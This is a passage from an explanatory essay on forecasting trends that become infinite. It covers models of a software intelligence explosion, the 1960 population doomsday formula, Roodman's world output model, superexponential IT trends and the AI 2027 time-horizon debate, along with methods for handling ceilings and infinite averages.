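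### A software feedback loop with a ceiling

Another Forethought study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by Davidson and Houlden, models how fast the software loop could run. The model begins when AI can do all the research at an AI company, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The amount of hardware then stays fixed, so only software improves.

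In the model, research requires both thinking and computing power for experiments. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The balance between these effects depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Successive doublings of efficiency take less and less time if r is above 1, and more and more if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel.

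Davidson and Houlden's central values are 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, so each doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the last. They assume that software efficiency recently doubled every three months and that AI researchers would at first make progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 11 months, so software efficiency would become infinite.

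Software on fixed hardware can't improve beyond the best possible program, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling on its progress. They lower r by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. With the central values, r falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude, and each doubling then takes longer than the one before.

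They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated researchers. The first 2 to 6 would bring AI up to the efficiency of human learning, and another 4 to 10 would go beyond it. The items on their list added up to as many as 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, but they reduced this to 10 because some items might count the same gain more than once.

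Running the model with many random values from their ranges gave a 57% chance that software alone would achieve at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance that it would achieve ten or more. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, when better software and more computing power contributed about equally. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute for training AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase. At tenfold a year, even the 32 orders of magnitude in Forethought's rough note would last only 32 years.

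Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that only one significant figure deserves attention, so the results are about 60% and 20%. The estimate of r illustrates the uncertainty. The best data come from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raised this to 4 because better training also makes models more capable and because researchers keep improving models after training. They then lowered it to 1.2 because the hardware would no longer grow and the easiest improvements would already be gone. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether r is above or below 1, and each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

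They name other weaknesses in the model. It describes how much AI would improve software but not how, and it includes no pauses for safety checks. Earlier AI systems might already have found many of the improvements that it credits to the fully automated researchers, which would make the explosion smaller. The estimate of the software ceiling is mostly guesswork, and returns might fall steeply long before software reaches it or stay high until just below it. But the model also holds hardware fixed, which makes its results too cautious if companies keep adding chips.

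In the model, enough extra thinking can always make up for a lack of computing power for experiments. This assumption matters especially for physical limits. It is false if researchers need large training runs to tell which ideas work, and hardware speed would then limit the speed of software progress however clever the researchers were.

### How much change fits below the ceilings

People draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. Some stress how distant the limits are. Even if Forethought's software estimate is too high by six orders of magnitude, software could still improve a millionfold on existing hardware. Ordinary transistors could become about a hundred times more efficient, and data centres use less than a millionth as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Limits this distant rule out infinite computing power but allow changes larger than any in the history of computing.

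Others expect growth to end far below the ceilings. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Past efficiency gains offer some support for this doubt. The largest measured gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden report is a hundredfold over three years, for the language model GPT-2, while their own estimate requires gains of at least a millionfold. For hardware, shortages of grid connections, memory and capital are already slowing construction, though the physical limits are still many doublings away.

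Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose r stays at 0.6, which is within Davidson and Houlden's range. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about 15% longer than the last. The first ten doublings would still take less than eight months, because the AI researchers start out so fast. After 15 doublings and a year and a half, the pace would be back to one doubling every three months, as it was before AI took over the research. The 30th doubling would come after 13 years, later than if the old pace had continued. In this model, progress would surge and then slow down for a long time, without physical limits playing any part.

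## What became of earlier forecasts that reached infinity

Growth can fall below a forecast curve long before it meets any physical limit, as happened with the best-known forecast of infinity. That forecast was about human population rather than computing power, but its equation led to a hyperbola, as Moravec's did.

### World population, 1960

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

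They began with animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up, and their numbers follow a logistic curve. People can communicate, however, so they can cooperate against nature as well as compete with one another. Von Foerster and colleagues therefore supposed that a larger human population would grow faster. If N is the population and a₀ and k are positive constants, they took the growth rate to be a₀N^(1/k), which gives

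dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

The solution is N = K/(T − t)^k, where K is another constant and T is the date of the singularity.

They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7% (root-mean-square error). Because k is almost exactly 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

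Von Foerster and colleagues gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. This margin covers only the uncertainty in the constants and assumes that the equation is right and will stay right. They had some reason for confidence, because by their calculation Napoleon could have used the same formula with the evidence of his time and come within 30 years of the same date.

The table compares their formula with approximate United Nations estimates, in billions of people. The last column gives the yearly growth rate that the formula requires.

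| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

For more than 30 years, the formula's main fault was that it underestimated the population. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the singularity. But when he included the data since 1960, the data no longer supported the equation, and he replaced it with curves that level off.

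Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that the growth rate of the world's population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The United Nations projects a population of about 8.3 billion in 2026.

Falling birth rates ended the feedback between population and technology. For most of history, better farming and technology allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more inventions. In the twentieth century, families in most of the world began to have fewer children, so further progress raised living standards instead. Physical limits did not cause this change, since 8.3 billion people is only about 60 per square kilometre of land. A feedback loop in computing could fail in the same way if chip companies kept the gains from better chips as profit and stopped spending them on research.

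Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to keep births level with deaths. In 1960 that would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the present birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 level. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen as well.

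Even if birth rates had stayed high, the population could not have followed the curve to its singularity, because human reproduction has a minimum generation time. In 2010 the formula required the population to double in the next eight and a half years, but a baby born at the start of that period would still have been a child at the end of it.

### World output, 2020

Economic output did not slow down as much as population, and it may be a better measure of the capacity to invent things. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Informally, the equation in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

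growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock,

where y is output, s and B are constants, and δ covers steady gains and losses such as depreciation. Without the last two terms, a positive B gives a hyperbola and a B of zero gives an exponential. Roodman fitted the equation to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the main term by about 46%.

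The shocks represent events such as wars, epidemics and lucky inventions. In some of Roodman's simulations, output exploded before 3000 BCE, and in others it still had not done so by 5000 CE. He had hoped that the randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But when the model started from the output of 2019, the chance of avoiding it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. A bad shock usually only delays the singularity, because the feedback starts again from the smaller economy.

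The figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ allows for chance events and for errors in the constants, but it assumes that the model's equation is right. Roodman knew that infinite output was physically impossible, and Vox quotes him as saying that an explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". He took the result as a sign that output might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth might destroy something it depends on, such as natural resources.

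He also thought that people who expect steady growth shared the burden of explanation. Standard economic models produce a constant growth rate only if the economist assumes that some input grows at a constant rate. If every input, including technology, depends on past output, growth almost always speeds up or slows down.

The model fits the whole period well, but the last two centuries less well. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and then compared the next figure with the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions.

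Growth has stayed slow since then. With a B of 0.55, a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2047 has an annual growth rate of about 1.8/(2047 − t) in year t, which is 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Actual output grew by an average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period, and has grown by roughly 3% a year since. Growth would have to triple almost at once to return to the curve, though a few slow decades do not refute a model with random shocks.

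In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) attributes the change to the same fall in birth rates that ended the population forecast. For 10,000 years, extra output could support more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke once families stopped turning higher incomes into more children, and income per person in the leading economies then grew at a steady rate. AI could restore the loop if machines did the work of people, because extra output could then buy more machines to do that work.

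Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, doubts that the smooth acceleration happened. He argued in a 2020 essay that most population and output figures for the period before about 1500 are close to guesswork. Without those figures, a sudden increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the remaining data about as well as a hyperbola does.

Roodman's account of his data shows how sparse and uncertain the early figures are. The first, for 10,000 BCE, is an estimated four million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard allowance for bare subsistence. The next is for 5,000 years later. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates are widely used, half-jokingly acknowledged that they had occasionally made numbers up.

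Garfinkel's objection seems strong to me, because most of the evidence that growth was already speeding up before industrialization comes from the early figures. Other curves also fit the same history. In 2000, Robin Hanson described it as a sum of exponentials, each growing faster than the one before. No single exponential reaches infinity in finite time, though the sum of an endless series of faster and faster ones could.

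### Information technology, 2011

Computing has better records than ancient farming. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether its progress had really been exponential. They used six series, which measured

- information stored per unit of volume, and per dollar;
- the speed of sending information along a cable, and that speed per dollar and kilometre;
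- calculations per second, and calculations per second per dollar.

Five of the series began in the nineteenth century. Those for calculation ran from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-setting machines, so that each series followed the best performance available at the time.

The team fitted the formula

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

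where α, β and λ are constants. As λ approaches zero, this becomes the exponential e^(α+βt). If λ is negative, it is a hyperbola with k equal to −1/λ, and its doubling time shrinks in a straight line towards zero. With a λ of −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shrink by about 0.07 years every year, or by 3.5 years over half a century. The advantage of this formula is that one constant decides between the two kinds of growth, so the data can choose.

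In all six series λ was negative, and the difference from zero was statistically significant. Nagy and colleagues had also allowed for the tendency of machines above the trend to have neighbours above it, which can make random variation look like a curve. They concluded that information technology had not grown at a constant exponential rate over its long history.

Three curves fitted the data about equally well, and the differences were too small to choose between them: a hyperbola, the double exponential Kurzweil had proposed, and two exponentials joined at a single break, with faster growth after it. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier found such a break in computing speed around the Second World War. The dates of the singularities were too uncertain to be useful.

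Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) drew a bolder conclusion from the same data in *The singularity as a phase transition*. They argued that forecasters should take singularities seriously because growth must change its character before the date T, even though nothing becomes infinite. This follows only if the curve is a hyperbola, and their own tests could not rule out a double exponential, which has no such date.

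Later data give little evidence that doubling times keep shrinking. The fastest general-purpose supercomputer passed 10¹² FLOP per second in 1997, 10¹⁵ in 2008 and 10¹⁸ in 2022. The first thousandfold increase took 11 years and the second 14, so the doubling time lengthened from about 13 months to about 17. Koomey's figures for operations per joule, which none of the six series measured, also show a slowdown after 2000.

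Pilz and colleagues' growth rates for power and efficiency imply that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, speed doubles every eight or nine months, faster than at any time in the supercomputer record above. Much of the increase came from building larger machines, and AI calculations also use less precise numbers, so the two records aren't directly comparable. Someone who joined them could still find superexponential growth, much as Nagy and colleagues did when they combined data on mechanical calculators and electronic computers.

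A plain exponential often fits data over shorter periods. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls exponential trends in technology "surprisingly common" and cites a later study by Nagy's group. This is compatible with the 2011 result, because a slow change in the doubling time may show up only over a century.

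### The length of tasks that AI can do, 2025

The newest forecast of this kind uses time horizons, which measure AI systems by how long their tasks take people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them software and research tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. METR found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months.

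*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, came with a model that extended METR's trend to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do all the programming that an AI company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. In one version, the 80% time horizon started at 15 minutes in 2025. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave this version a weight of 45%.

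They published no equation for the curve. A pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked it out. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each one is shorter by a fraction α, the first n doublings take

t = T₀ + (1 − α)T₀ + (1 − α)²T₀ + … = (T₀/α)(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ).

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks to zero, so all the doublings together take T₀/α. With a T₀ of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, that is 45 months. Solving for n and multiplying the starting horizon H₀ by 2ⁿ gives

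H = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α)).

For an α of 0.1 the exponent is about −6.58, so the curve is a hyperbola with k equal to 6.58.

The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/α, so it has no effect on the date of the singularity. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 had demonstrated this by running the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes requires about 36 doublings, which would take 44 months under the formula. The horizon would then go from 15 minutes to infinity in the one remaining month.

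AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but rejects the test. It argues that doubling speed depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the same rule implies that they take about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds. The singularity would then come after 163 years instead of 45 months.

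This answers the nanosecond test, but the date still depends entirely on T₀ and α. An α of 0.05 would double the 45 months, and an α of 0.2 would halve them. The original model fixed α at 0.1 in every simulation, although the forecasters had no measurement of it. titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

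AI Futures Project accepted several corrections and paid titotal $500. The most important correction fixed a programming error in the part of the model that calculates how much AI speeds up AI research. When run backwards, the faulty version implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had separately estimated a gain of 3% to 30%. This fix alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Combined with corrections from Peter Johnson, another critic, and from the project itself, it moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029.

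The AI Futures Project then rebuilt its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. The largest change was that AI speeds up AI research less before that point, partly because the old model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The new model also assumes slower growth in computing power and staff, and includes the computing power needed for experiments.

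The new model usually keeps a curve that becomes infinite, with each doubling about 8% easier than the last. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that switching to an ordinary exponential, with his other settings unchanged, moved his forecast for the automation of coding from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to four months, as in the most recent data, the date was 2030.

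The table roughly compares the growth rules from *AI 2027* with METR's newer measurements. It applies the rules to 50% time horizons because most of METR's published figures are for those. Both rules start from one hour, the time horizon that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Measured horizon (hours) | Each doubling 10% quicker | Doubling every 4.5 months |
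|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | about 12 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 | at least 16 | 9.4 | 7.4 |

AI progressed faster than either rule, and much faster than the original seven-month doubling time, which would have given only 3.3 hours after 12 months. The growth was not necessarily hyperbolic, because an exponential that doubles every 3.4 months would reach about 11.5 hours after a year, close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The full *AI 2027* model also rose faster than the simple rule in the table, because it included the speed-up from AI research.

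METR introduced a new set of tasks with *Time Horizon 1.1*, and in March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. The values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the table predate that correction. A 20% cut would bring Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.3 hours, exactly on the first curve. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

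In December 2025, Kokotajlo had worried that METR would stop measuring time horizons before anyone could tell whether they were growing exponentially or heading for infinity, because longer tasks cost more to build and to test on people. The simple curve reaches infinity around the start of 2029. When it passes 16 hours, more than two years earlier, it still looks much like an exponential.

### Why a task length can be infinite

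An infinite time horizon sounds as absurd as an infinite population, and titotal objected to it for that reason. Read literally, it would mean completing a task that takes a person forever. AI Futures Project replied that the time horizon compares AI with people and does not count the steps in a task. If an AI can do everything that people can do, however long it takes them, with at least an 80% success rate, its 80% time horizon is infinite by definition, because there is no task length at which its success rate falls below 80%.

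METR's researchers had made the same point when they introduced the measure. Such an AI's horizon might still be finite, though enormous, if its success rate kept falling slowly as tasks got longer and dropped below 80% for tasks that take people thousands of years. AI Futures Project considers this less likely but possible.

The definition also allows the horizon to grow exponentially for years and become infinite only when AI overcomes its last weakness in long tasks. AI Futures Project thinks growth would accelerate before then, because very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that masters them for one length should soon manage the next. This is a reasonable argument for superexponential growth at some stage, but it does not establish that each doubling is 8% or 10% easier than the last. Eli Lifland, who wrote that part of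 the reply, says his own guesses about task difficulty fit the formula only loosely.

Unlike the time horizon, computing power can't become infinite by definition, because it counts physical operations. AI Futures Project's equations relate the time horizon to effective compute rather than directly to calendar time. If each doubling of the horizon needs 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before, the infinite series of doublings needs only 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude as the first doubling. If the first doubling takes a threefold increase in effective compute, the time horizon would become infinite after an increase of about 920,000-fold, on computers that still performed a finite number of operations per second.

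## How to forecast with a trend that has no upper limit

The dates in *AI 2027* depended on a curve that its forecasters chose, and anyone who extends a trend beyond its data has to make a similar choice. For example, suppose an imaginary country measures its total computing power every two years from year 0 to year 8, with an error of about 10%, and gets 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 2.6 and 4.8 units. The government now wants to know what to expect in year 12.

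### Finding the date of infinity

The best-fitting exponential doubles every 3.6 years and misses one of the measurements by 20%, so the forecaster tries a hyperbola. If k is 1, the reciprocal of computing power should fall in a straight line. The reciprocals are 1.00, 0.77, 0.63, 0.38 and 0.21, and the best straight line through them reaches zero at about year 10. Computing power is therefore roughly 10/(10 − t), which becomes infinite two years from now.

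The formula T₀/α, from the debate over *AI 2027*, gives the same date. T₀ is the time the first doubling takes, here five years, and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before, here 0.5. The trend therefore reaches infinity at 5/0.5, or year 10.

The next step is to look for other curves that fit. All three in the table pass within 10% of every measurement.

| Year | Measured | 10/(10 − t) | 0.925/(1 − t/14.6)² | exp(0.44(e^(0.19t) − 1)) |
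|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | – | infinite | 9.3 | 12 |
| 12 | – | none | 29 | 48 |

The middle curve is a hyperbola with k equal to 2, and it becomes infinite at year 14.6. The last is a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. The measurements support all three about equally, so the date of infinity comes from the choice of formula.

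### Changing the starting value

A simple way to test how much a forecast depends on the assumed shape of the trend is to divide the starting value by a million, keep everything else the same, and see how far the forecast date moves.

If computing power doubled every five years, starting with a millionth as much would delay every later level by 20 doublings, or about 100 years. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Starting with the original amount, computing power reaches 1,000 units at year 9.99. Starting with a millionth of that amount, it gets there a third of a second before year 10, less than four days later. The forecast date therefore barely depends on how much computing power the country has. The 15-nanosecond test of *AI 2027* worked the same way.

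A forecaster can reply, as the AI Futures Project did, that a lower starting level would also make the first doubling slower. The growth law dA/dt = A²/10 produces the same curve as the rule when computing power starts at 1, but if it starts at one millionth, it takes ten million years to become infinite. The rule and the law match the measurements equally well and differ only in whether the doubling time depends on the number of doublings since year 0, as in the rule, or on the present level of computing power, as in the law. The forecaster has to say which it depends on and give evidence about how the feedback works.

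In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suggests playing with a forecasting model until it gives a stupid answer, then working out why. He thinks the *AI 2027* model failed because its acceleration starts too early. It should start only once AI can do tasks that take people several minutes, because AI hardly speeds up research before then.

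Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model handles changes in its inputs better. In the version Sandberg presents, AI systems join a fixed number of human researchers, and the doubling time of computing power per dollar shrinks as this community grows. The singularity comes after about 4.5 years with the original spending on AI, 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and 21.5 years with a hundredth. The forecast therefore depends on spending, which somebody could measure.

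### When a ceiling becomes visible

The forecaster might hope to find a ceiling in the data. Suppose that the country's computing power had instead followed a logistic curve with ceiling L, and let E be the value it would have had if its early exponential growth had continued. The logistic value is then

y = E/(1 + E/L).

The logistic curve y falls below the exponential E by the fraction (E − y)/E, which equals y/L, where L is the curve's ceiling. A logistic curve that has reached 3% of its ceiling is therefore 3% below its exponential.

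| Doublings before the exponential reaches the ceiling | Exponential, share of ceiling | Logistic, share of ceiling (also its shortfall) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

If measurements have 10% errors, a logistic curve's bend starts to stand out only when the curve is about 10% below the exponential, roughly three doublings before the exponential would reach the ceiling. If computing power started at 1 and doubled every two years, the exponential would reach a ceiling of 1,000 at year 20, and the bend would show at about year 14. With a ceiling of a million, the bend would show at about year 34. Over the first ten years, the two logistic curves differ by at most 3%.

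Measurements accurate to 1% would reveal the bend three and a half doublings earlier. In practice, forecasters will detect it later than these figures indicate, because they must estimate the growth rate from the same data and can easily mistake the start of a bend for a slightly lower rate.

Other ceilings leave no sign in early data. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) writes the growth equation as dy/dt = r·H(y)·y, where r is the early growth rate and H is a brake that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling. In a logistic curve, the most common sigmoid (S-shaped curve), H falls steadily from the beginning. In one of the paper's examples, H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, so growth is purely exponential until then. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period would contain no information about the ceiling. A data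 centre's grid connection may act in much this way, since it hardly slows expansion until the connection is nearly full.

### How well logistic fits have predicted ceilings

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) measured the errors by fitting logistic curves to simulated data about 35,000 times. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence as 95% for about the same conditions.

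That is good accuracy, but it comes late, because a quantity at half its ceiling has only one doubling left. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, whereas a real forecaster doesn't know whether the logistic is the right formula. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, a study of growth models, finds that data from only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve leave an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites researchers who don't trust any estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

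Forecasts made by fitting a curve with a ceiling tend to be too low. Modis warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

Sandberg and colleagues describe the same bias in more general terms. Fits made too early usually put the bend close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the present level, whatever the true values are. They recommend treating that ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that whatever slows growth acts strongly from the start. One of their examples is a July 2020 paper that predicted 14 million coronavirus infections worldwide, when the actual number was at least ten times as high. Forecasters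 have likewise repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production since the 1950s, while production kept rising.

The method was also tested on a logistic curve with a known ceiling of 1. Each estimate used five points from the first half of the curve, with random errors of about 0.05 added. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages make the method look better than it is, because a single estimate is much less certain and because the calculation started from the assumption that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range that happens to be centered on the right answer.

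In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons up to November 2025 and estimated that it had already passed its inflection point, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a time horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's later scale, so the implied ceiling was probably no more than about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared.

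Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as a rigorous forecast. They preferred a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for the step-by-step reasoning that developers added in 2024. This model puts the bend in the reasoning curve at June 2026 and stays close to METR's exponential until about July. By May, leading systems had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, so time horizons may never show which forecast was better.

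### Why a ceiling hardly changes a hyperbola's dates

A forecaster who can't estimate the ceiling from the data can still take one from physics. If the trend is a hyperbola, the height of the ceiling makes almost no difference to when growth stops. The curve 10/(10 − t), with t in years, reaches 1,000 at year 9.99, a million less than four days later, and a trillion about five minutes after that. Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a trillion therefore delays the end of growth by less than four days.

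The date depends much more on how long the feedback lasts. Suppose growth stops accelerating in year 9, when computing power is 10 units, and continues exponentially at the rate it has reached, doubling about every eight months. Computing power then passes a million units in the middle of year 20 instead of at the end of year 9. If growth stops accelerating now, in year 8, computing power passes a million units in year 32.

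Forecasters can use physical limits to estimate how high computing power could go, but the limits help very little in estimating when it would get there. The timing depends on whether faster computers keep shortening the time to the next improvement, which in turn depends on factories, power stations and research.

### When the average is infinite

The forecaster will usually be unsure of the date of infinity, T. Suppose that every date from year 10 to year 20 seems equally likely, and that each possible hyperbola passes through 5 units in year 8. Then

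A(t) = 5(T − 8)/(T − t).

In year 10, computing power is 5 + 10/(T − 10). The median of T is 15, so the median forecast for year 10 is 7 units. The chance that T is exactly 10 is zero, so computing power in year 10 is certain to be finite, but its average is infinite.

To see why, we can divide the possible dates into bands. T has a 9% chance of falling between 0.1 and 1 year after year 10, and these dates add about 2.3 units to the average through the term 10/(T − 10). T has a 0.9% chance of falling between 0.01 and 0.1 years after year 10. These dates are a tenth as likely, but the term is ten times as large, so they add another 2.3. There are infinitely many such bands, and each adds the same amount. The same happens for any k of 1 or more if dates just after the year in question remain possible.

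A computer simulation hides the problem because it draws only finitely many dates. The average is typically near 14 with a thousand random dates and near 21 with a million, and it keeps rising as more are drawn. A single average from such a simulation therefore mostly reflects how many dates were drawn.

Cost-benefit analysis also fails when the average forecast is infinite. Suppose the government will spend $1 million on power lines for each unit of computing power it expects in year 10. No budget would then be too large. Giving the hyperbolas a probability of only 1% doesn't help, because 1% of infinity is still infinite. If two projects both have infinite expected benefits, the government can't rank them, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

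Setting an upper limit on computing power makes the average finite. If computing power cannot exceed a million units, the average for year 10 is about 20 units, and the government should spend about $20 million. If the limit is a million times as high, the average is 34 units, which raises the budget by less than a factor of two. A rough estimate of the physical limit is therefore good enough.

The repair works less well for year 12. By then there is a 20% chance that T has passed and computing power is at its ceiling. With a ceiling of a million units, the average is about 200,000 and the median is 12. The average rises in proportion to the ceiling, so a budget based on the average would depend almost entirely on the ceiling, which nobody knows well. The government would do better to ask for the probability that computing power will pass particular levels. It could also value each tenfold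 increase equally, which would make a ceiling of a million million worth only twice as much as a ceiling of a million.

### Turning the curve into a usable forecast

The easiest option is to keep the hyperbola and state when it stops applying. If builders need at least three months to double the country's computing power, the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) stops applying at year 9.5, when it reaches 20 units, because after that its doublings take less than three months. titotal accepts that someone could defend the curve in *AI 2027* as an approximation over a short period, but wants evidence for its shape within that period. The government can check the forecast against each new measurement up to year 9.5, but this approach can't give it an answer for year 12. The forecaster has to publish the cutoff in advance, since otherwise they could dismiss any failed prediction as outside the forecast's range.

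Adding an uncertain ceiling to the trend allows a forecast for every year and makes averages finite. The forecaster draws the ceiling at random from a wide range, for example from 100 units up to a physical limit, and reports the resulting spread of computing power for each year. One way to score the forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual value. However, the curve still rises to its ceiling impossibly fast and then abruptly stops growing, so the dates are no more believable than before.

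A slowing term changes the speed as well. Suppose that no doubling can take less than m years. A simple equation with this property is

t = c(1 − 1/A) + m·log₂ A,

which gives the time t at which computing power reaches A. The first part is the hyperbola, and the second adds m years for every doubling. With m at three months and c at 9.4, the curve fits all five measurements to within 10%. So does a curve with m at one year and c at 7.4.

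| Curve | Reaches 1,000 units | Reaches a million units |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola with k = 1 | year 9.99 | year 9.99999 |
| Hyperbola with k = 2 | year 14.2 | year 14.6 |
| Double exponential | year 14.8 | year 18.3 |
| Slowing term, three months | year 11.9 | year 14.4 |
| Slowing term, one year | year 17.4 | year 27.3 |

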